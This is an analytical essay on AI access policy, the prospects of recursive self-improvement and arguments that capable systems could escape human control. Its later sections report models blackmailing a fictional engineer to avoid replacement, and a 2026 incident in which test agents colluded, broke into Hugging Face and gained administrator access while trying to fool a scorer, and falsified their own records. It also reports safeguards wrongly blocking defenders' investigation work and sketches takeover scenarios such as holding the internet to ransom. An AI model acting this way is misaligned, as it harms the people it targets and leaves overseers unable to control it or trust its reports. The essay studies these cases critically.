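Companies that withhold an ability from the public still have it themselves, as do the governments and customers they choose. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, after which people would live on a share of its output. In his view, progress has always come from individuals pursuing their own aspirations. His longer essay of August 2026 argues that wide distribution is itself a safeguard against concentrated power, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

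Zuckerberg's plan doesn't necessarily give people ownership of their AI. His 2025 letter says that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source", and a person whose superintelligence runs on Meta's computers depends on Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also wants a fully private mode in which not even Meta could see the information an agent has about its user. That would reduce the company's power over its users but make misuse much harder to detect.

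Open weights give users more independence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on banning them, compares the choice between open and closed models to one between being free yeomen and corporate serfs, because only a downloaded model can truly belong to its user. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that a government that favours closed models could interfere with people's access to information.

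In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter making a related case, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that nobody can recall released weights, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They add that a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine.

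Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had already needed such a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers that month, the company tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS reports. The incident shows that safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

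Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might let someone make a biological weapon quickly, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own.

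Amodei usefully distinguishes cybersecurity from biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers, so giving defenders a powerful tool may make everyone safer. No equally quick repair exists for a new disease. Equal access can't create a balance of power in biology either, because retaliation doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Restricting help with biological weapons also takes very little freedom from anyone else. A monopoly on hacking tools would threaten freedom more, because its holder could spy on everyone.

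People who value liberty have another reason to accept a few narrow restrictions. A government that can't control dangerous tools will be tempted to watch the people who might use them. Bostrom argues that general protection against easily made weapons would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

### Four sets of terms

The main options protect different people and fail in different ways. One is tiered access, which gives ordinary users a restricted version of a model and reserves its most dangerous abilities for vetted users.

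| Terms | What they protect | How they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Users' independence, privacy and choice of supplier | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy |
| Hosted access with safeguards | The public, through refusals and monitoring | Some attackers get through, honest users meet refusals, and the company gains power |
| Tiered access | Defenders and researchers who need dangerous abilities | The company may choose the wrong people, and small organisations may not qualify |
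| Licensed advice | Users, from an assistant's mistakes | Supervision is expensive, and people without a doctor or lawyer may get no help |

Anthropic's handling of its strongest models is an example of tiered access. Ding and Anderson report that the company kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable's safeguards, however, blocked Hugging Face's investigators. An organisation under attack can't wait weeks for approval, so AI developers should vet likely defenders in advance, including hospitals and small firms they have no connection with.

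### What half a year is worth

Tiered access works only while the withheld ability is hard to get elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Astral Codex Ten puts the general gap at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. If that continues, an ability that a company restricts in January could be in a model anyone can download by summer.

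Half a year is useful in computer security, because defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one. The developer of an open model can do something similar. Z.AI, a Chinese company, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so the method won't protect everyone.

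In biology, six months would hardly be enough to begin preparing. Protection has to include measures that work whichever model an attacker uses. Homeland Security News Wire lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and RAND recommends combining restrictions on access with checks on materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A check on DNA orders can stop someone who has already received help from an open model. Google DeepMind also plans to give researchers trusted access to its most advanced models through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is a form of tiered access.

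The gap may also widen if developers of open models start withholding weights or limiting what their models can do. Krikorian argued in July that most companies releasing the strongest open models were beyond Washington's reach, and described China as encouraging the models' spread. By November, Ding and Anderson had reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without weights and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. China's commerce ministry had also proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. American law may not reach these companies, but the Chinese government can restrict them, and they have their own reasons to be careful.

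DeepSeek went further in December 2026 with a policy that treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company will assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It plans to test models intended for download without the hosted service's protections, because those protections aren't included in the weights. This is the right test for an open model. But DeepSeek still judges its own products, and the policy doesn't commit it to withholding any particular one.

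A sensible rule would therefore set terms for each ability separately. Tutoring, translation and ordinary programming should be open to everyone, including in models that people can own and alter. Defenders should get powerful hacking abilities first, and others should get them once defenders have had time to fix their systems. Only vetted researchers should get help that could let a small group cause an epidemic, and developers shouldn't release the weights of models that can provide it. This rule works only if tests can identify such abilities and enough developers follow it.

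### Advice that needs a licence

Medical and legal advice raise a different problem, because the danger is usually that the assistant will make a mistake that harms the user. Russell told the World Economic Forum that society doesn't let unlicensed people recommend treatment for serious illness or give certain kinds of legal and investment advice. He would apply similar penalties to a company whose AI gives such advice. Doctors could still use AI as a diagnostic tool if it met strict requirements.

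Russell said governments should fine companies that let their systems give unlicensed medical advice, rather than leave enforcement to lawsuits by people who have already been harmed. Governments fine speeding drivers without waiting for them to kill someone, he said. When companies reply that they can't reliably stop a model from giving such advice, he compares them to a nuclear operator who says it is difficult to stop the plant from exploding.

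Russell recognises that many people have no doctor nearby or can't afford one. He therefore suggests letting an assistant deal with minor complaints but requiring a licensed person to supervise once the condition might be serious. He rejects the objection that this would cost too much, arguing that a company that earns money from hundreds of millions of users can pay for supervision on a similar scale.

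Suppose, in another invented example, that one in ten of 1.2 billion users describes a possibly serious condition each year, and a doctor spends ten minutes on each case. That would take 20 million hours a year and require nearly 12,000 doctors working 1,700 hours each. A very large company might be able to pay them, but countries that already have too few doctors can't get more through money alone. Small companies and charities probably couldn't offer such a service.

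Triage also depends on the assistant recognising which cases are serious. In Bean's trial, a model wrongly told one user to lie down in a dark room, and a supervising doctor would never have seen that user. If the assistant sent every headache to a doctor to be safe, the doctors would have no time for the dangerous ones.

It may therefore be better to license the assistant as well as the person who supervises it. Medicines already have to meet safety requirements before anyone may sell them, as Russell pointed out to NDTV. A regulator could require the developer of a medical assistant to show, in trials with ordinary people, that its users recognise emergencies at least as often as people who search the internet. The standard could be lower where patients would otherwise have no care.

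Legal advice probably needs a lighter rule in most cases. A tenant who gets a wrong answer about a deposit can lose money, but can often still appeal or negotiate, and many tenants would never have paid a lawyer. Stricter supervision makes more sense where a mistake could lead to prison or deportation. Lawyers and doctors should help set these standards, but they shouldn't decide them alone, because they also have an interest in keeping out a cheap competitor.

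Licensing works best when a company runs the assistant, because a regulator then has someone to fine. When a person asks a downloaded model about a rash, no company is running it. That is closer to reading a medical textbook at home, which most countries let people do at their own risk.

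## Whether development could stop at human level

Rules about access are easier to write if everyone knows roughly what an assistant can do and expects that to stay the same. Many people would accept human-level assistants but refuse anything more capable. But a program that is as good as one lawyer can be copied ten thousand times overnight, so a machine that only matches one person may already let its owner do more than any group of people could.

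### What a program can do that a person can't

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system about as able as the median person at most cognitive tasks, a much lower bar than Russell's. It then lists the advantages such a system would have over that person. The system could read several books in seconds and keep far more in mind at once. More computing power would let it think faster or follow many lines of thought in parallel. Its operators could pause it, move it to another machine and restart it. They could also copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies could pool their experience.

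The ability to be copied is probably AI's most important advantage over people. Each doctor takes about a decade to train, whereas a developer can train a model once and then copy it. Today's assistants use only part of this advantage, because developers generally fix the weights when training ends. What one copy figures out while helping a customer doesn't reach the others unless someone stores it for them or trains a new version.

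*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper, observes that machines tend to overtake people soon after matching them at a task. The paper also points out that microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, but this comparison is less useful and can exaggerate AI's advantage in speed. A language model performs an enormous number of operations to produce each word, so the ratio is a poor measure of how fast it thinks.

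*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model that learns by imitating people need not stop at their level, because it imitates a great many people at once and can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can also use tools and write new ones. Some systems do not depend on human examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself.

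AlphaZero could do this because the rules of a game determine who won. Genewein and colleagues know of no comparable test for general ability beyond the human level, and they think its absence could stall progress. Human level itself therefore doesn't seem to be a barrier, but systems will probably pass it first in subjects where a computer can easily check the answer.

### Eight billion assistants

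Suppose each of the world's eight billion people had an assistant that worked at human speed and never stopped. Together the assistants would work 192 billion hours a day, or 24 billion eight-hour days. That is about seven times what the world's workers could do in a day if there are roughly 3.5 billion of them, and six times if there are 4 billion. If the 3.5 billion workers take two days off each week, the ratio rises to nearly ten.

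This calculation leaves out the supply of computers. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. Eight billion agents would be more than 250,000 times as many. One company's platform doesn't measure the world's capacity, but the comparison gives some idea of the gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The trends may not continue, partly because people can block data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

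The calculation also assumes that software can do all work, but somebody still has to do physical work such as unloading ships. And it adds up efforts that may cancel out, because eight billion assistants with different owners would spend some of their time haggling with one another or writing competing job applications.

Copies of an AI that work together may gain less from numbers than people do. Human teams do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical copies can benefit in the same way. Copies are also likely to share mistakes, so a second copy checking a diagnosis may well miss an error that a second doctor might catch.

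The sevenfold figure is a count of hours, not a forecast of output, but it still shows why the level of each assistant isn't the only thing that matters. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that could outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, perhaps working ten times faster than they did. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would qualify. Household assistants wouldn't, because each one works on its owner's affairs. But whoever runs the computers could put many of them to work on one problem while their owners are asleep.

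A ban on more capable models would therefore leave a gap unless it also limited how many copies may work together and how fast they may run. Whether the ban covered efficiency research would also matter, because most of the fourfold annual fall in cost comes from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware alone improves by about 1.5 times a year. That compounds to a factor of 58 over ten years, compared with about a million for hardware and algorithms together.

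### AI that does AI research

The copies could also work on AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People now usually call this recursive self-improvement. In 2026, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for AI that can improve AI without human help.

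By the looser definition, it has already begun. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 no person is involved. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5.

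Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records. The index therefore describes who does the work at Anthropic, as judged by Anthropic, and doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic released with it in July, is more relevant to speed. Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. These findings are compatible with the August figure, because a model can lead many tasks and still need someone to decide which tasks are worth doing.

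Other figures mostly show how heavily the companies use their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. On GitHub, lines of code grew far more than releases did, so these figures are not evidence of an eightfold increase in progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more telling comparison, because it concerns judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

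### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, try to calculate how much help from AI would be enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and research progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing.

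In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows just as fast. One more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. If no one hires more people or buys more chips, the extra research effort has to come from the better AI. So each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last. As a formula, with *r* for the return to research and *e* for the proportional gain in research productivity per point, the condition is:

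*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1

Based on past trends, *r* is about 1. The 6.5 comes from how scores have risen with computing power, so *e* has to exceed about 0.15.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

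The 9% isn't reliable enough to be very reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful for research, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first. They also admit that they have almost no direct evidence about *e*, on which the result depends. The calculation also leaves out money, although a company whose AI improves can earn more and spend it on chips.

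Passing 15% might also produce only a short burst. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI helps with only one, making that one free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers see agents taking only the low-hanging fruit. Experiments also need computing power and time, so even a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster has to wait for the results.

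*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as each discovery takes more work, provided that enough contributors work in parallel and share what they find. Copies of a model are well suited to both. METR's researchers, who also worked on the economists' paper, review the possible bottlenecks and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

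### How near this is

AI has most clearly surpassed people in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint, Russell said in November that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within a few days. That may overstate the result, since a problem isn't solved until its proof has been checked, and mathematicians still have to read any proof that a computer hasn't checked. But even a fraction of that result would be beyond any human mathematician.

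The record in AI research is much more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. The Decoder describes how METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving a version that people had already highly optimised, and the models made only small contributions. This was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but a system that is going to drive AI research by itself will have to pass tests like it.

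In February 2026, Russell gave a 75% chance that the current push for AGI would fail because of technical limits he thinks it may not overcome. He added in Sinha's interview, *75 per cent chance that current AI development pathways would not lead*, that failure would bring a "mini ice age" in AI research for another decade. Around the same time, he told Hindustan Times that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that he had never believed larger language models alone would produce it.

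In November, however, Mint reported Russell as saying that AGI was one to four years away. Hindustan Times, covering the same conversation, attributed a range of 2027 to 2030 to the heads of AI companies. In its account, Russell said that they see more of the latest models than he does and that he didn't know where the leading edge was. One to four years from November 2026 nearly matches the 2027 to 2030 range, so Mint probably presented the executives' estimate as Russell's. He may have become less sceptical since February, especially after the results in mathematics, but neither article shows that he gave up the 75% figure.

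Executives know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. People outside the companies have been more cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave it 8%. These forecasts concern a different event from Clark's. The survey is also older than most of the evidence above, so the gap between insiders and outsiders may have narrowed.

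### Where to draw the line

"Human level" would be a poor legal limit because a system surpasses people at different tasks in different years. A law that banned only systems better than people at every task would apply too late, and one that banned systems better at any single task would cover pocket calculators. Commercial pressure makes the limit harder to maintain, because customers want developers to fix whatever their assistant still does badly, and each fix removes one of the weaknesses that keep it from being superhuman.

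It would make more sense to restrict specific activities, above all AI research without human involvement and very large numbers of copies working on one project. Few organisations have enough computers for either, and students could keep their AI tutors and scientists could still develop specialised tools. However, it would be difficult to know when a company had broken the restrictions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The jump in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads took six months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

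Russell doesn't think AGI is inevitable. He told Sinha that biologists moved from cloning single-celled animals to cloning sheep, but people decided not to clone humans because it would be extremely harmful. He also said AI will be harder to stop because, by his rough calculation, AGI could make the world economy ten times larger. Nobody expected that from cloning, so people would have a much stronger incentive to break any agreement to stop developing AI.

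## Why more capable systems might escape human control

If that incentive leads someone to build a superhuman system, people may be unable to correct or stop it. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, discussed this remark and supplied the argument that Turing had left out.

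### The argument from power

Russell's argument comes to four premises:

1. People have power over the world, and over other species, because of their intelligence.
2. A superhuman system would have more intelligence than people, and so more power.
3. Unless its aims matched ours, it could get its way against us.
4. Nobody knows how to make its aims match ours.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should expect a superhuman system to lead to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future.

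In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas also produced the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them room. Few people hate gorillas, but people wanted the forest for other things and the gorillas couldn't stop them. Russell told NDTV that a chimpanzee couldn't say how humans might wipe out its species, because it can't conceive of a nuclear weapon. People might likewise fail to understand the danger from a superhuman system until it was too late. That may be true, but the claim is hard to test if nobody can describe the danger.

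One weakness of the comparison is that human power over gorillas comes from tools, language and large organised groups as well as from intelligence. A brilliant person alone and unarmed in a forest has little power over a gorilla. Gorillas also didn't design people, train them or control their food supply, whereas developers design and train AI systems and can cut off their electricity. A superhuman system would therefore start with great ability but only the access that people had given it. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of how the system would get more access and why it would use its access against us.

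### A goal that leaves something out

Russell describes two ways a machine's aims can go wrong. The older problem comes from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. King Midas had the same problem when he got exactly what he asked for and everything he touched turned to gold, including his food.

An invented example shows why this problem gets worse as machines improve. A town has 100 units of river water and values its crops and its river equally. The value of each is the square root of the water it gets, so if the farms get *f* units, the total value is √*f* + √(100 − *f*). The town tells a machine to grow as much as possible and forgets to mention the river.

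| Water sent to the farms | Value of crops | Value of crops and river |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (before the machine) | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A clumsy machine that diverts only 70 units does hardly any harm, but a perfect one dries up the river while doing an excellent job by the only measure the town gave it. Even without any fear of death, the machine would have a reason to resist correction, because if the townspeople closed the sluice, there would be fewer crops.

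In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast debate with the Harvard psychologist Pinker, Russell argued that adding the river to the objective would not be enough. Any number of goals still adds up to a single ranking of possible futures, he said, and people will leave things out of it. An objective with a thousand terms might need another million. Lists of human values don't mention the colour of the sky, because nobody has to choose it, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

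Russell added that a powerful machine will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme, because that helps it do better on the things listed. He also cited the researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that such a machine will try to acquire computing power and other resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Russell used these points to explain how a system might come to seek more access than people had given it.

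### Goals picked up from people

Today's assistants don't fit the standard model neatly, because their training begins with imitation. Russell thinks this makes matters worse. The people who produced the training text wanted to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse or win votes. In his 2024 talk to fellow researchers, *AI*, he argued that a network trained to imitate people with goals is likely to acquire similar goals. It would then pursue them for itself instead of helping people pursue theirs. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a human to marry it, which is a normal goal for a person but not one that anybody needs a machine to have.

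This argument makes it plausible that AI systems acquire goals by imitating people, but doesn't establish it. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a network trained on the work of millions of writers might learn to represent all their goals without adopting any. After this imitation stage, developers also train the model by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. That reintroduces the problem of fixed objectives, so a modern agent could have both problems.

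### A sudden loss of control

On the fast route, a system actively resists correction. Russell told NDTV that such a system would also have a reason to wait, because governments that could still respond after a catastrophe would shut down the AI industry. A system that planned ahead would therefore act only when people could no longer regain control.

Russell's most concrete example is an AI system taking over the internet. People could get rid of the system only by shutting the internet down, which he thinks would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed, Hindustan Times reports. The system would in effect be holding the world to ransom. A system might also manipulate people, for instance by convincing each of two nuclear powers that the other was about to attack. This is easier to imagine than most of the alternatives because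 AI is already persuasive in experiments.

Some of Russell's other scenarios weaken his case. He told NDTV that machines with a better grasp of physics might block the sun's radiation for a few days and turn the Earth into a ball of frozen nitrogen and oxygen, killing everyone in about 72 hours. Nobody knows how to do that, and heat stored in the ground and oceans would keep the air from freezing that quickly. Pinker complains that many discussions use "superintelligence" as if it meant "magic", and his complaint is fair here.

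### A slow loss of control

People could lose control slowly, without any machine turning against them. An office worker teaches an AI system to do the work, and the firm then dismisses the worker. The same thing happens in governments and universities until machines run them. By then, people have also lost much of the skill they would need to take the work back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might let this happen. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But the paper argues that a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions can't function without people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to make things that ordinary people want. Governments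 need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and a ruler has to take some account of a crowd if soldiers might refuse to fire on it.

If AI systems did most of the work, the pressures that keep states responsive to their citizens would weaken together. Taxes would come mainly from the profits of automated companies, and machines would guard the state. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to decide what laws to pass, draft them and even understand the existing law. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

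Leaders who saw the danger might still feel unable to refuse to hand decisions to AI. A company that keeps a person in charge of every purchase and investment could lose to one that lets software decide in seconds, and a country that relies on human officials and generals has the same fear of losing to its rivals. If people think machines will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the machines sooner. Companies that profit from automation can also use some of the profits to lobby against limits.

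People might hardly notice at first that they were losing influence over what the economy produces, because they could be richer than ever. In the worst case, automated businesses would eventually outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

This route doesn't depend on Russell's fourth premise. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, people as a whole could still lose control, much as the six neighbours with loyal assistants all ended up worse off. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

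Their account is weaker on how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In them, a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Residents who have already stopped American data centres are a small example of people refusing.

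Oil states also include a counterexample in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least when citizens still staff the government and the army. Jedlička expects serious social conflict but doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He says that AI's course may branch, reverse or change abruptly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why states listen to people, the timing of any resistance matters a great deal, because strikes work only while the strikers' labor is still needed.

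### The engineer's email

Several AI models have already behaved in ways that look like resistance. In tests in 2025, researchers gave models scenarios in which an engineer seemed about to switch them off or replace them. Some models went through the engineer's email, found he was doing something he shouldn't, and threatened to expose him. Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that such tests show "for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation.

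The tests show that a model can come up with blackmail and use it, which would harm a real engineer whatever the model's motive. That is reason enough not to give an assistant unsupervised access to a company's email. The tests are much weaker evidence of a survival instinct. The researchers invented the engineer and his secret, and presented the threat to the model together with a way to escape it. A model that has learned from many thrillers may simply be continuing the plot. A lasting drive to survive should also appear without a staged story, and it should persist from one task to the next. Blackmail in a staged episode can't establish either, however often it occurs.

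### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

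The agents did all this to pass a test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

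METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

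These figures are rough because METR had AI systems classify the reasoning and had no time to check the results carefully. The text a model writes as it reasons also may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour.

Even so, a drive to survive doesn't explain the episode well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but agreed when other agents pressed it. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, which made the sacrifice smaller, but a system determined to keep running would still have been unlikely to volunteer.

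Resource-seeking of the kind Omohundro predicted is easier to find. Two thirds of the sampled agents sought computers or login details that would be useful for many purposes, though their ultimate aim was only a passing score. OpenAI wanted to measure accurately what its models could do, but the agents pursued the score instead. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during earlier training, and that the training had then reinforced it. This looks more like the problem with fixed objectives than a human desire for power learned from books. The agents' loyalty to their "peers" is harder to explain, but OpenAI suspects that unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams.

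Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but most carried on. A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask politely for access, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records METR searched, only three to six considered alerting a person. Agents that could state the rules still broke them, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to match a machine's aims to ours by explaining the rules.

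The agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the records could still have misled a person who later relied on them.

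For the investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. Nobody asked them to establish how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their report therefore shows that a drive to survive isn't needed to explain what happened, but it can't rule out that these models have one.

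The incident also doesn't show how ordinary assistants behave. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The company has an interest in that result, but it is plausible. It is only partly reassuring, because developers have to test new models before they know which safeguards will work.

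Russell told NDTV that OpenAI had lost control of its systems, which was true for several days. But people regained control. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on 19 July. The agents never had enough control over the world's computers to make stopping them ruinously expensive.

### Whether a clever machine would want power

Pinker's best-known objection is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He says humans have both because natural selection made their ancestors compete for mates and scarce resources, but a machine that someone designs needn't want to compete. It needn't try to protect itself either. His phone doesn't stop him from dropping it in the toilet, and a bee will sting to protect its colony even though stinging kills it.

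Russell agrees that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate, and none of his premises requires one. The machine in the river example has only the goal of producing crops. The Hugging Face break-in supports his reply, since the agents took over other people's computers without any sign that they were trying to rule anyone.

Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" means much, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can keep increasing. Russell accepts that it isn't a single quantity but denies that this matters, because chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people and still have little chance against us.

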